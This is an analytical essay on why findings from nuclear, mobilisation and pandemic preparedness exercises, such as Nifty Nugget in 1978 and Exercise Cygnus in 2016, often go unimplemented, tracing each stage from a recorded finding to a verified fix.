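# Why findings from nuclear and pandemic preparedness exercises go unimplemented

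## What an exercise produces and how a finding becomes a fix

In a preparedness exercise, officials, soldiers or health workers rehearse for an emergency by responding to an invented scenario, such as a mobilisation for war or the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, while evaluators take notes. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which records what worked, what failed and what should change. Each strength or weakness in the report is called a finding. Governments have run such exercises for decades to prepare for nuclear war and pandemics, which are too rare and destructive for anyone to learn on the job. The same weaknesses often reappear in the next exercise or in a real emergency, years after someone recorded them.

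Four exercises matter most here. In Nifty Nugget, in 1978, the US government rehearsed mobilising for a war in Europe and moving forces there. Proud Saber 83 was a later US mobilisation exercise under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. In Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, more than 950 representatives of British government departments, health bodies, local responders and prisons worked through a simulated influenza pandemic over three days. Crimson Contagion, in 2019, was a large influenza exercise involving US federal agencies and several states.

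### Types of exercise

The standard American doctrine, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), sorts exercises into seven types. Four are based on discussion. A seminar is mostly lectures, and a workshop produces a document, such as a draft plan. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario for players to discuss. In a game, teams make decisions under rules and see the consequences. In the other three types, participants act in real time. A drill checks one function in one organisation. In a functional exercise, staff coordinate under time pressure but usually only simulate moving people and equipment, while in a full-scale exercise they move them for real. Planners also use the term "command-post exercise" for exercises such as Cygnus, in which headquarters staff act out their roles but no field forces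 move.

The type of exercise limits what participants can find. People at a tabletop exercise can discover that two agencies both believe they are in charge of the same thing, but not that the masks in a stockpile have perished, because finding that out requires opening the boxes.

Exercises serve purposes besides finding faults. *Management Of The Joint Chiefs Of Staff Exercise Program Has Been Strengthened* (1985), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists the official objectives of US joint military exercises. These include testing war plans, training units and taking part in defence arrangements with allies. A commander whose main aim was to train staff has achieved it by the end of the exercise, whether or not anyone acts on the findings.

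### The after-action report

In the procedure FEMA recommends, the players first hold a "hotwash", a group discussion of how the exercise went. Evaluators compare what happened with what the plans called for, look for the root cause of each gap, and draft a report with an overview of the exercise, an analysis of performance and a list of corrective actions. A good observation states the issue, the analysis behind it and its consequence. The exercise director sends the draft to the participating organisations, whose senior leaders review and confirm the findings. Those attending an after-action meeting then settle the corrective actions and give each one a deadline and an owner, the person or body responsible for carrying it out. These go into an improvement plan, which may be an appendix to the report.

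This system is sensible up to the end of the meeting. After that, FEMA leaves each organisation to set its own process and timetable and to keep its own leaders informed. HSEEP's chapter on improvement planning does not assign any outside body to check. That chapter is three pages long, compared with at least 25 for the chapter on designing and developing exercises.

People who do this work distinguish a lesson observed (or identified) from a lesson learned, which requires that something has changed. NATO's handbook for its lessons staff (2022) reserves "lesson learned" for an improved capability or better performance that results from a remedy. In NATO's usage, a lesson is identified once someone has established the root cause, proposed a remedy and named the authority that should order it. The UK Government's voluntary *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance*, updated in February 2025,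 counts a lesson as learned only after an evaluation finds that the fix succeeded, and as "embedded" only if the change lasts, in exercises and in real events.

Practitioners' stock explanation for why the same problems return is that "lessons were observed, but not learned", as *Why Do Lessons Learned Often Fail?* puts it. This is true but explains very little, since it only restates that nothing changed. A better explanation has to identify the point at which work on the problem stopped.

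### The steps from finding to fix

Someone must notice a weakness, record it, accept it as worth acting on, assign it to an owner, fund the work, carry it out, verify the result, and later retest the same capability. These eight steps tend to fail in different ways.

An exercise can expose only the weaknesses that its scenario touches. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that before COVID-19, no exercise in any of the four UK nations had tested a new infectious disease at epidemic or pandemic scale, so nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Two expert witnesses on health inequalities, Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, reviewed material from 12 exercises and found no mention of the specific needs of vulnerable people. Better follow-up would not have closed gaps like these, because the exercises never identified them.

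Some problems go unrecorded for more personal reasons. Staff who keep quiet about a problem commonly tell NATO that sharing it would bring embarrassment or blame, that it isn't worth sharing until there is a solution, or that the material is classified. Written records can also be incomplete or vague. GAO auditors examined 11 annual analyses that US military commands had written about their own exercise programmes and found that only one covered every topic the Joint Chiefs required. One command reported that an exercise "met its objectives successfully" without saying what they were, which left no basis for a corrective action.

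At the acceptance stage, someone with authority can decline to act on a finding. In NATO, that authority either approves a lesson and tasks somebody with the remedy, or "notes" it, which sends it to an archive and ends the process. Officials following the British guidance can mark a lesson "No Action" and enter their reasons in a register. Refusal is legitimate, since some findings are wrong and others are not worth fixing. The problem is when findings are excluded for reasons other than merit. After a critical GAO review in 1979, the Joint Chiefs set up a remedial action program to assign exercise problems to someone and make sure they were acted on. It took problems only from selected exercises, and only those that needed high-level action, so most problems stayed outside it. Units may have fixed some of the smaller ones within a week, but the central system had no record of them, whether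 fixed or not.

Exercise Alice, a British rehearsal in February 2016 for an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS, is an unusually clear example of failure at the assignment step. The exercise produced 12 actions. The Department of Health, which had commissioned it, was responsible for allocating them but never did, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The department's top civil servant testified that it had partly pursued some of them. Among those it did not complete was a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before. The paper required no legislation and hardly any money, but someone had to be assigned to write it.

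The body that spots a problem may lack the power to fix it. The UK Government therefore advises organisations to record the "lesson owner", who identified the issue, separately from the "implementation action owner", who must act on it.

Agreeing on a fix and funding it are separate decisions, often made at separate meetings. NATO expects leaders to commit the resources when they approve a lesson. In FEMA's scheme, the after-action meeting produces agreed actions with owners and deadlines, but no budget. Funding comes up at a periodic planning workshop, where corrective actions from past exercises are considered alongside new plans, scheduling conflicts and the wishes of senior leaders.

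Someone then has to carry out the fix. NATO lists the common pitfalls as too few staff, untrained staff, roundabout procedures, badly written observations, and insufficient resources, especially for long and complex plans. Work on a fix that takes three years also has to continue after the people who promised it move to other posts.

Verification means checking that the remedy worked, not just that the owner finished the task. NATO uses "validation" for evidence that a remedy solved the problem, but in the British guidance, "validate" is an early step in which people involved in the event check that the finding is accurate, before anyone has fixed anything. A "validated" lesson can therefore be near the end of the process in NATO's usage or near the start in the British one. NATO also treats an independent check as optional; an outside expert may assess the result "when time allows".

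The last step is a retest. FEMA advises organisations to plan several years of exercises that build on one another and take earlier corrective actions into account. Retesting is harder across departments. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reported that US agencies did not routinely work together to monitor results from exercises and real incidents, and had no joint process for deciding which capabilities most needed exercising. Retesting a shared weakness then depends largely on a planner happening to choose a scenario that includes it.

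Some arithmetic shows how ordinary slippage adds up. The numbers are invented and are not data. Take findings that are already in a report, so that six steps remain, from acceptance to retest, and suppose that 80% of the findings that reach each step get past it. The share that reaches the end is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. No office along the way did badly, since each passed on four findings out of five. Making one step perfect lifts the total only to about 33%. To bring 80% of findings all the way through, every step would have to succeed about 96% of the time. Real steps are not equally hard, of course, and this matters for the remedy. If one step passes only 20% of findings, it loses more than five steps at 80% do together, and reformers should go after that step and leave the others alone.

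### Closing a finding on paper

An organisation closes a finding when it marks the corrective action as finished, but the work this requires depends on how the action was written. FEMA advises that corrective actions be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, several organisations in the fictional Central City are confused about who does what when hazardous materials escape. The city will hold a seminar to clarify their roles, complete the final planning for it within 90 days, and identify the people to invite within 105 days.

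Both deadlines are for preparations, so the city could meet them before anyone had attended the seminar, and could close the whole action by holding it. HSEEP lists the seminar as one of its seven exercise types, with limited interaction from participants, and includes an after-action report among its outcomes. The model response to an exercise finding is therefore another exercise, of the least demanding kind, and another report. A seminar may well clear up confusion about roles, but the same doctrine contains a much better measure, a sample target for assessing, containing and starting to clean up releases at a given number of sites within a given time. An action written against that target would stay open until the responders had met it.

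The UK Government's model is stronger on this point. Within six weeks, staff revise a faulty procedure for approving public messages. They then practise it in a small tabletop exercise and pass it to the exercise team to test in the wider annual programme.

Plans and meetings do not prove that an organisation would now perform differently. GAO defines a capability as the combination of leadership and organisation, planning, personnel, training, equipment and systems, and assessment that a mission requires. A new plan changes one of these elements. Stock in a warehouse, trained staff or a law in force changes others, and an inspector can check for them directly. Plans and meetings still have value, and for some findings a rewritten procedure is most of the remedy.

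### Four kinds of fix

Findings differ in what their fixes need, and the need determines who can close them.

| What the fix needs | Who has to act | Closure on paper | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure | The organisation itself | It issues a revised plan | Staff follow the new procedure in a retest |
| Money | Whoever controls the budget | Officials write a business case | Stock is in place, or new staff are at work |
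| A law | Ministers and the legislature | A draft bill sits on file | The power is in force and officials can use it |
| Agreement between agencies | Two or more bodies, often with no common superior below the top of government | They hold a joint meeting | Each does its part when another calls on it |

The British finding about late public messages is procedural, because the plans made no provision for the absence of key people and the organisation could change those plans by itself. Laboratory capacity for mass testing needs money. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted that building test and trace systems before the pandemic would have taken significant investment, but judged it plainly worthwhile. Other findings need agreement between agencies. When GAO auditors analysed after-action reports on biological incidents, they separated out the findings that involved several federal departments,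 because no single agency can prepare for such incidents alone.

Officials are most tempted to work around a problem when it is a legal one. At Exercise Alice, participants discussed whether the authorities had the legal right to restrict people's movement. One pragmatic suggestion was to ask people to isolate themselves at home and to contact them daily. That turns a legal problem into a procedural one. It may be a good idea for 50 patients and their contacts, but it leaves open what happens when people refuse or when there are too many to telephone.

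Many findings need more than one kind of fix. A working quarantine system needs legal powers, money for accommodation and support, and agreement between health officials and local authorities about who delivers the food. A single department can finish the procedure alone, so that part is most likely to be ready first, and the department may then mark the whole finding as closed.

Sorting findings this way also gives a rough test of competing explanations for why they lapse. If the main reason is that nobody is paying attention, cheap procedural fixes should go undone about as often as expensive ones. If the main obstacle is money or authority, procedural findings should get fixed while the other three kinds keep coming back. Alice's unwritten briefing paper supports the first explanation, but it is only one document from one department.

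## Case records: command-and-control weaknesses found in Cold War exercises

American mobilisation exercises of the late 1970s and early 1980s provide a longer record than Exercise Alice. The Pentagon rehearsed much the same task several times in six years, so a weakness found in one exercise could easily recur in the next. Many of the weaknesses were in command and control, the arrangements by which leaders learn what is happening and get orders to those who carry them out.

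### The system and its early tests

The US Defense Department created the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS, pronounced "wimex") in the early 1960s to connect the president, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff with American commands around the world. It consisted of radars and satellites that warned of attack, command posts in bunkers and aircraft, and the communications between them. In the 1970s the department added mainframe computers at the major headquarters, which engineers gradually joined into a network. Pearson's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (2000) treats the warning sensors, the computer network and the strategic modernisation of the 1980s as one history.

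Nuclear command and conventional mobilisation make different demands on such a system. A nuclear order is short, but it has to arrive within minutes, even if some command posts have been destroyed. Mobilisation is slower and involves far more data. Staff need to know which units are ready, where they are, and which aircraft or ship will collect them and on what day, and they have to keep updating this information as the war changes. Both tasks require headquarters to know the state of its own forces. A war in Europe was also a likely route to a nuclear one, so a staff overloaded with mobilisation traffic might soon have had to advise on nuclear weapons too.

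The overlap was only partial, though, because the military had dedicated channels for nuclear orders. A jammed mobilisation computer is therefore weak evidence that a nuclear order would also have got stuck.

MOBEX 76, the first of the big rehearsals, involved only the Army. *The Indispensable Role of Exercises in National Preparedness* (Creamer, 2025) reports that it ran for 31 days, included 590 reserve units and identified 186 problems with mobilising and deploying troops. Creamer, a retired Army colonel who wants such exercises revived, does not report what happened to those problems, so it is unclear whether the Army fixed most of them or very few before the next exercise.

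In 1977 the military tested a prototype of the WWMCCS computer network, and many attempts to use it failed. Fixing it would take money, engineers and time, and the next national exercise was only a year away.

### Nifty Nugget, 1978

In the autumn of 1978, the Joint Staff ran Nifty Nugget, a 21-day command-post exercise. The staffs of 24 military commands and 30 civilian agencies simulated reinforcing Europe after a surprise attack on NATO by the Soviet Union and its allies. The Federal Preparedness Agency ran a parallel exercise, REX-78, to test whether civilian departments could mobilise and work with the Pentagon.

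The players had to move about 400,000 men and 350,000 tons of ammunition across the Atlantic, according to Air Force Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983). Much of this never arrived, the fighting units used up what did, and NATO lost the simulated war. Creamer thinks the severity of the defeat shocked the government.

Transport aircraft were the most obvious shortage. Air Force officials later estimated that flying all the outsize equipment to the front would have taken perhaps ten times the 77 C-5A transports they owned. The war plans for different regions together required many more aircraft than the military could provide, a conflict that emerged when the players had to carry out several plans at once. Other findings were problems that people rarely anticipate. Medical care in Europe was inadequate, so casualties had to fly home, and for every three evacuation flights another aircraft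 had to carry the medical kits back. Once the kits ran out, many patients travelled in aircraft without lavatories or proper seats.

One organisation handled military air transport, another handled sea transport, and a third moved units to the airfields and ports. In a June 1980 report on the exercise, Defense Department officials described the liaison between them as haphazard. Civilian agencies did not understand their part in a mobilisation and, in Creamer's summary, could not communicate with each other or with the Pentagon. Some also lost staff to the war because the armed forces were counting on recalling veterans, who made up half of the Border Patrol.

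There were also legal gaps. No document set out all the president's emergency powers, and the government had no register of young men for a draft.

General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the exercise's "no-fault" climate, in which nobody would lose their job over a failure, helped participants learn. It probably also made the record franker, since people often keep quiet for fear of blame.

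The Pentagon first responded with organisational changes. A new steering group of senior officials began work on a master mobilisation plan, and in 1979 the Joint Chiefs set up the Joint Deployment Agency to combine the plans of the three transport organisations. The agency's main tool, the Joint Deployment System, matched the schedules of units travelling to ports and airfields with those of the ships and aircraft due to collect them.

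### Proud Spirit, 1980

The Joint Chiefs held another exercise, Proud Spirit, over 13 days in November 1980, when the new arrangements were barely in place. Tension was again rising in Europe, and civilian agencies again took part through a parallel exercise. Commanders sent a WWMCCS computer so many questions about which units were ready and where they were that it put the queries in a storage buffer until a quieter period. Technicians then took 12 hours to retrieve the information, by which time it was out of date. As in 1978, the network also mismatched aircraft with the loads waiting for them at American bases.

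Procurement managers also found M-16 rifles so scarce, and American production so slow to expand, that they considered ordering some from South Korea.

Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, nevertheless reported that the exercise had confirmed the value of many remedies adopted after Nifty Nugget. He judged the Joint Deployment Agency an improvement on the old fragmented arrangements, but admitted that its automated systems needed considerable work.

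The planners had made Proud Spirit easier, which weakens this verdict. Players did not have to simulate combat, and the crisis stayed in Europe. The planners also assumed that most American civilians had already left the continent in good order. In the 1978 exercise, nearly a million of them had come home in a rush, landing at air bases that were already overloaded. The computer problems reappeared even under the easier conditions, so they clearly remained. Weaknesses that did not reappear may have been fixed, or the exercise may not have tested them hard enough.

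Proud Spirit led to the creation of another body with responsibility for the problem, the Emergency Mobilization Preparedness Board. By 1983 the board was under the president's national security adviser and had 12 working groups across the government.

### Proud Saber 83

Proud Saber 83 took place over ten days in November 1982, which is why some accounts call it Proud Saber 82. Its scenario was a global crisis, which made it harder than Proud Spirit in at least that respect. Afterwards a senior Pentagon official said at a briefing that the country was in a "markedly better position" to mobilise, and pointed to big improvements in calling up reserves. Caspar Weinberger, who had succeeded Brown, acknowledged persistent shortages in general terms. Air Force Magazine judged, from what it could gather, that the exercise had gone very well.

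A Reagan administration official told Air Force Magazine that the Joint Deployment System had "straightened out" the coordination problems of the two earlier exercises. But the magazine's account includes no timing from Proud Saber to compare with the 12-hour delay of 1980. Engineers may have fixed the delay, or commanders may have sent fewer queries.

The Air Force and the Army ran live movements alongside the exercise. Soldiers from Fort Sill in Oklahoma drove more than 90 miles to an air base with howitzers and missile launchers. Within 36 hours they had loaded 940 tons of equipment and more than 600 troops onto 32 transport aircraft. Live loading tests crews and equipment, but a headquarters can still lose track of which unit belongs on which aircraft.

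The Army held separate exercises for some shortfalls. In the 1981–82 exercise Grand Payload, the Army and the Selective Service System, the agency responsible for the draft, tested part of the process of inducting untrained recruits. From 1984 the Army also ran Certain Sage, an annual test of recalling retired soldiers, usually with several hundred volunteers. Creamer singles these out as attempts to work on known weaknesses, and all his examples concern manpower, not computers.

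The Joint Chiefs completed their own detailed analysis of Proud Saber in April 1983, five months after the exercise, which was too soon to record whether later repairs to the computer system worked. The evaluations of two later mobilisation exercises, Proud Scout in 1987 and Proud Eagle in 1989, would be the most likely sources for that information. The Pentagon replaced WWMCCS in 1996, but this does not show that anyone had fixed the old machines before then.

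### Nuclear exercises and the limits of declassified records

Findings from nuclear command exercises are harder to trace. In 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, ordered a snap test of the plan for evacuating the president from the White House, and he later recalled that the helicopter came late. Such a finding is easy to check, since the drill can be repeated and timed a week later. But Brzezinski's account covers only one afternoon and doesn't show whether later crews met the target.

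In March 1982, officials simulated a nuclear attack on the United States in an exercise called Ivy League, with former secretary of state William Rogers playing the president. The exercise is better known for its participants, and for the impression it made on Ronald Reagan, who watched part of it, than for any faults it identified.

Nuclear command links did improve in these years. Air Force Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I* (1984) says they had top priority in Reagan's programme to modernise strategic forces, which was making them more numerous, more mobile and better protected. Reagan had announced the programme in October 1981, five months before Ivy League, so the exercise at most reinforced a decision he had already made.

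Historians of these exercises depend on documents that officials agreed to release on request. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, has obtained and published many nuclear records this way. Officials have the most reason to withhold details of how a president would receive warning and order a strike, and findings about nuclear command consist largely of such details. The worst failures and their repairs may therefore be missing from the public record.

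After-action reports also record failures more fully than fixes. Evaluators write down what went wrong within a few months, but any fix may come years later, through a software contract or budget line that does not mention the exercise. Anyone who reads only the evaluations will tend to overestimate how many problems persisted. Public statements tend to understate the number because officials like to report progress, and these statements make up most of the available record for 1978. Air Force Magazine noted in 1983 that the details of Nifty Nugget were still classified.

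### Why so many findings from Nifty Nugget led to action

Katherine Kuzminski, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Military Times that the headline from Nifty Nugget was "a total failure". She disagreed, because the purpose of the exercise was to expose gaps. The government also acted on many of them.

| Weakness in 1978 | Response | Position by 1983 |
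|---|---|---|
| Three transport organisations with poor liaison | Joint Deployment Agency and a shared scheduling system | Mix-ups recurred in 1980; officials now called the problem solved |
| No register for a draft | Registration resumed in 1980 | In force |
| Unbalanced presidential powers to mobilise manpower | Congress raised the limit on reservists called up before a national emergency from 50,000 to 100,000 | In force |
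| Too few transport aircraft | New, enlarged and refitted aircraft | Under way |
| Industry unable to expand output quickly | A task force proposed stockpiling components with contractors | The administration was asking Congress for the money |
| Computers mismatched aircraft and loads | Work on automated systems | Mismatches again in 1980, plus a 12-hour delay; later position unclear |

A lack of money or authority does not explain the pattern as a whole. Congress changed the law on reservists and the Air Force got its aircraft, but the matching of aircraft with their loads, which needed neither a new law nor a new fleet, went wrong again in 1980. Cost did matter for industry, where the Pentagon would have had to spend large sums in peacetime on production that it might never need.

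Air Force officers told Air Force Magazine that Nifty Nugget had given them "great political leverage" with civilian officials and Congress, and one said the military had long known about the aircraft shortfalls. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, so it had an interest in this version of events, but the dates support the officers' point. The Air Force had flown a stretched version of its C-141 transport in March 1977 and chosen the KC-10 tanker that December, well before the exercise. In these cases the finding helped people who already had a remedy and wanted money for it. The slow computers had fewer such advocates. The magazine wrote in 1984 that command and control had been a lower priority than weapons in the 1970s.

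Two crises in late 1979 brought in more supporters. Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in November, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December. Carter called for draft registration in January 1980, about a month after the invasion and 15 months after Nifty Nugget. The exercise had documented the need, but the timing suggests that he acted when he did because of Afghanistan. The two crises also led the Pentagon to create a rapid deployment force for the region, which needed much more air and sea transport. Nifty Nugget probably affected what the government bought, and the crises probably affected how soon it did so, but there is no way to test this.

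Changing who was responsible also helped, although some accounts overstate this. The Joint Deployment Agency is much more likely than FEMA to have resulted from Nifty Nugget and REX-78. It dealt with a specific finding and did not need a foreign crisis to justify it. Creamer writes that the government created FEMA in the aftermath of the two exercises. FEMA did open in 1979, but Carter had sent Congress the plan for it in June 1978, four months before the exercises.

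The Joint Deployment Agency also shows how little an owner can do without authority. It could combine the schedules of the three transport organisations but could not give them orders. They got a common commander only in 1987, when the Pentagon created US Transportation Command. This was nine years after the exercise in which poor liaison between them contributed to a simulated defeat.

Congress raised the limit on reservists and paid for the aircraft. It also moved the funding for joint exercises from the services to the Joint Chiefs, a change that GAO credited in 1985 with better budgeting and control. That money didn't cover fixing the problems the exercises found, but regular exercises gave officials a reason to expect that someone would look at the same problem again. Creamer gives much of the credit to the White House, which drove the programme under both Carter and Reagan.

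Several causes were therefore at work at once, and a single case is not enough to separate them. Most plausibly, findings were implemented when someone with power already wanted the fix, and the events of 1979 increased the number of such people. The new agency mattered most for coordination problems, which no existing organisation could have solved alone.

It is unclear how much this improved the country's readiness. Creamer argues that the programme contributed greatly to victory in the 1991 Gulf War, and that without it the United States would have struggled to mobilise and deploy 500,000 troops. He may well be right, but that deployment was a much easier task than the one in the 1978 exercise. American forces had more than five months to build up in Saudi Arabia before the fighting started, while the players in 1978 had to reinforce Europe with the war already under way.

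### The end of the programme and the law of 2025

The programme ended soon after the Cold War. In 1994 FEMA's director, James Witt, told the president's national security adviser that the need to mobilise for a major conventional war had "virtually vanished". This was a defensible judgement with the Soviet Union gone, but it meant that the government stopped retesting what it had fixed.

Draft registration is still required by law, so a reviewer could mark the 1978 finding about it as closed. In 2024, however, Kuzminski and her colleagues at CNAS estimated that mobilising 100,000 conscripts would take about seven months at best, and possibly as long as three and a half years.

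Creamer thinks readiness may have fallen back to its 1978 level, but says he can't be certain because the federal government no longer runs an exercise that would show it. The Army restarted its own mobilisation exercises after the North Korean crisis of 2017–18. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, oversaw the work himself and required senior leaders to take part. After he left to become chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Creamer writes, the Army came to view the programme as "important, but not a priority". Subordinate commands have kept it going, and participation has since grown.

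Congress returned to the subject in December 2025. The annual defence law calls for a study modelled on Nifty Nugget that examines a conflict over Taiwan, the South China Sea or a similar flashpoint. Military Times reports that the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must work with the US commander in the region to assess whether the armed forces could rapidly mobilise, deploy and sustain their troops. They must also examine transport and coordination between agencies, both of which failed in 1978, and estimate how many reservists could reinforce combat units within 30, 60 and 90 days. Their findings and recommendations are due around the end of 2027.

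The Pentagon held at least five more mass mobilisation exercises between 1978 and 1989, although the newspaper writes that it shelved the idea after 1978. Those exercises gave officials a chance to see which fixes had worked. CNAS had recommended a full-scale exercise across the government every two years, but the provision, as Military Times describes it, requires one study.

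## Inquiry evidence: the fate of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus

The public record of Nifty Nugget is too thin to show what share of its findings led to a fix. Exercise Cygnus, the British influenza exercise of October 2016, is much better documented. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could compel ministers and officials to hand over documents and give evidence, and it published the government's own table of progress on the exercise's 22 lessons. *Module 1*, by the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett (2024), draws on more than 200 witness statements and oral evidence from 68 witnesses. Witnesses gave this evidence knowing how the pandemic had gone, and many had reputations to defend. Letters and minutes from before 2020 don't have that weakness, so they are the best evidence of when and why work stopped.

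### The exercise and its lessons

Planning for Cygnus began in 2014, but the response to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa delayed it. The scenario in Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) starts in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. A vaccine is on order but has not arrived. The participants came from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved governments, six prisons and eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies. They worked from their usual offices as far as possible and communicated by telephone and email. The three-day exercise was organised around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

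Public Health England judged that the country's command structures were a sound basis for a response, but that its plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The exercise produced four broad findings. No single document explained how all the organisations would work together (a concept of operations). The government needed legislation ready to relax normal rules in an emergency. It did not understand how the public would react to measures such as mass burials. And it could not expand some services, including social care, fast enough.

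Public Health England's *Annex B* gives more vivid detail. The National Health Service (NHS) planned to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials could not find out how many places there were because private firms ran much of the system. Local planners were using at least three sets of figures, all generated from the same data. Their reports to central government ranged from "under control" to "near catastrophic", and officials in London struggled to combine them. At the COBR meetings, people looked to the armed forces for medical staff, drivers, stand-in prison officers and help with public order, although soldiers would also be catching influenza.

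Many of the 22 lessons require very little, and an official could satisfy much of what they require by writing a paper. One calls for further work "to inform consideration of the issues related to the possible use" of population triage, which means rationing care when staff and equipment run out. Another recommends examining whether social care premises and staffing could be expanded. None has a deadline, and the lesson on managing excess deaths is addressed to seven departments. The foreword invites the organisations to assess whether any further action is appropriate.

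### Earlier exercises with similar findings

Earlier exercises had already exposed many of these weaknesses. In June 2003, Exercise Shipshape tested how England and Wales would handle SARS, a coronavirus disease that had spread from Asia. It pointed to the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, border health checks, protective equipment, spare NHS capacity and a strategy for care homes. In 2004, a Scottish SARS exercise, Bennachie, found that there were too many separate disease plans and that they needed updating. Participants in Cygnus made the same complaint 12 years later. Wales had run its own part of Cygnus in 2014, where the most serious failing was a lack of capacity in adult social care.

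Protective equipment came up again in two Scottish exercises, Silver Swan, on influenza, in April 2016, and Iris, on MERS. Hallett dates Iris to 2016 in one place and March 2018 in another. After Exercise Alice, the Department of Health left several actions unallocated. Besides the briefing paper on South Korea, these included a plan to expand MERS testing capacity and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The department also paused a study of East Asian quarantine methods during what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". In September 2020 it conceded that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

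A heading can recur even when people have acted on it, because a goal such as "surge capacity" is never complete. The UK had stockpiles of protective equipment by the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was mild enough that many of them went unused. An exercise in March 2015 also had a clear result. Hospitals in England rehearsed for Ebola and found that they could manage one patient but would have serious difficulty with several. Shortly afterwards, the health authorities created a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which commissioned four new treatment centres for airborne ones. Hallett counts this as a notable success, although the centres had eight beds in total.

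### The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board

Cygnus got much more attention from the top of government than Alice had. In February 2017 the National Security Council's sub-committee on threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies met to discuss it, with Theresa May, then prime minister, in the chair. The ministers agreed on a programme of work. They also wanted officials to look at encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and more radical ways of controlling transmission, all of which went beyond the exercise. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic.

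The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, co-chaired by officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health, began work in March 2017. Its plan covered hospital and social care, excess deaths, staff absence in critical industries, a draft bill, public communications and work with the local forums. All of it was due by early 2018. The plan left out all three of the ministers' extra ideas, and Hallett considers these omissions important. The ideas disappeared within about two months, long before Brexit planning could have displaced them.

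In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, warned the national security adviser about "a lack of resource committed to the programme". In April 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, and the Cabinet Office minister, David Lidington, wrote to members of the ministerial sub-committee. They reported progress, admitted there was more to do and promised an update in early 2019. When they wrote, the sub-committee had not met for 14 months. It never met again, and by January 2020 the government had in effect abolished it. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. It next met on 23 January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading in China.

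Ministers who arrived later were reassured to hear that the board existed, though having a board and a work plan did not mean that the board was meeting. Matt Hancock, health secretary from July 2018, testified that he had been "reassured that essentially everything was in hand" because there was a structure to do the work. BBC News reported that Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister from 2018, also told the inquiry he had been assured that the country was in a strong position.

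### What the government had finished by June 2020

In June 2020, officials reviewed all 22 lessons in the table that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published. They judged that the government had fully addressed eight, partly addressed six and was still working on the other eight. Hallett combines the last two groups and reports 14 lessons as incomplete. In Scotland, eight were incomplete when COVID-19 struck, including those on social care capacity and the fitting of protective equipment. The lower Scottish count doesn't show that Scotland did better, because the two counts have different dates and different officials may have classified half-finished lessons differently.

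The lessons can be sorted by the kinds of fix set out earlier. Many need more than one kind, so placing each under its main need is a matter of judgement. The officials didn't list which lessons were in each of their three groups, but their entries for individual lessons match their totals if lesson 2, which has no separate status, counts as partly addressed.

| Main need | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Ongoing or paused |
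|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure or plan (11 lessons) | 4: training, triage, staff absence, military help | 2: school closures, Britons abroad | 5: antiviral strategy, communications plans, wider involvement in communications, data for local responders, updated guidance |
| Agreement between bodies (8 lessons) | 3: meetings of the four nations' health ministers, situation reports, volunteers | 3: specialist advice, national support for local plans, measuring social care capacity | 2: delivery of antivirals, joint public messages |
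| Money or physical capacity (3 lessons) | 1: surge arrangements in health care | 1: extra social care places and staff | 1: excess deaths |

No single lesson has a new law as its main need, although the broad finding on legislation bears on 12 of them.

The government fully addressed 4 of the 11 procedural lessons, about the same proportion as in the other two rows. If money or authority had been the main obstacle, that proportion should have been the highest of the three. With so few lessons this is only a hint, but it points to a shortage of something that both cheap and expensive fixes need, such as the time of a small number of officials.

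The label "fully addressed" also overstated progress on some lessons. The lessons on triage and surge arrangements were counted as complete because NHS England had written two internal briefing papers, one of them jointly with the health department. The working guidance for hospitals was still in preparation in November 2019, and Hallett lists surge planning among the unfinished work. The lesson on staff absence was also marked complete, although the government had not sent businesses the checklist it had prepared for them. Some entries rely on systems that officials set up during the pandemic, such as a daily report on care homes. The position in January 2020 was therefore probably worse than the June table suggests.

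One entry instead understates what had been done. Officials marked the antiviral strategy as ongoing because they review it continually, but the country already had a stockpile of antivirals, and Public Health England tested the distribution service twice a year.

Progress on excess deaths is the hardest to assess. Hallett says that the board completed some of this work, and officials had drafted a planning framework by November 2019. But that month the board heard that capacity in some areas was likely to be far below what the plans assumed. Part of this gap was deliberate, because in 2010 a minister had allowed local responders to prepare for fewer deaths than the national planning figure.

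The clearest success was a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill. The UK government's *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020) credits it as the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in March 2020. Provisions from the draft made it easier for recently retired NHS staff to return to work and protected health workers against negligence claims. A draft was most of what the government needed, since Parliament could turn it into law within days. As with the aircraft after Nifty Nugget, the remedy partly existed before the exercise, because the Department of Health had already identified which rules would need to change. The drafters also had a list of requirements drawn up by participants in Cygnus.

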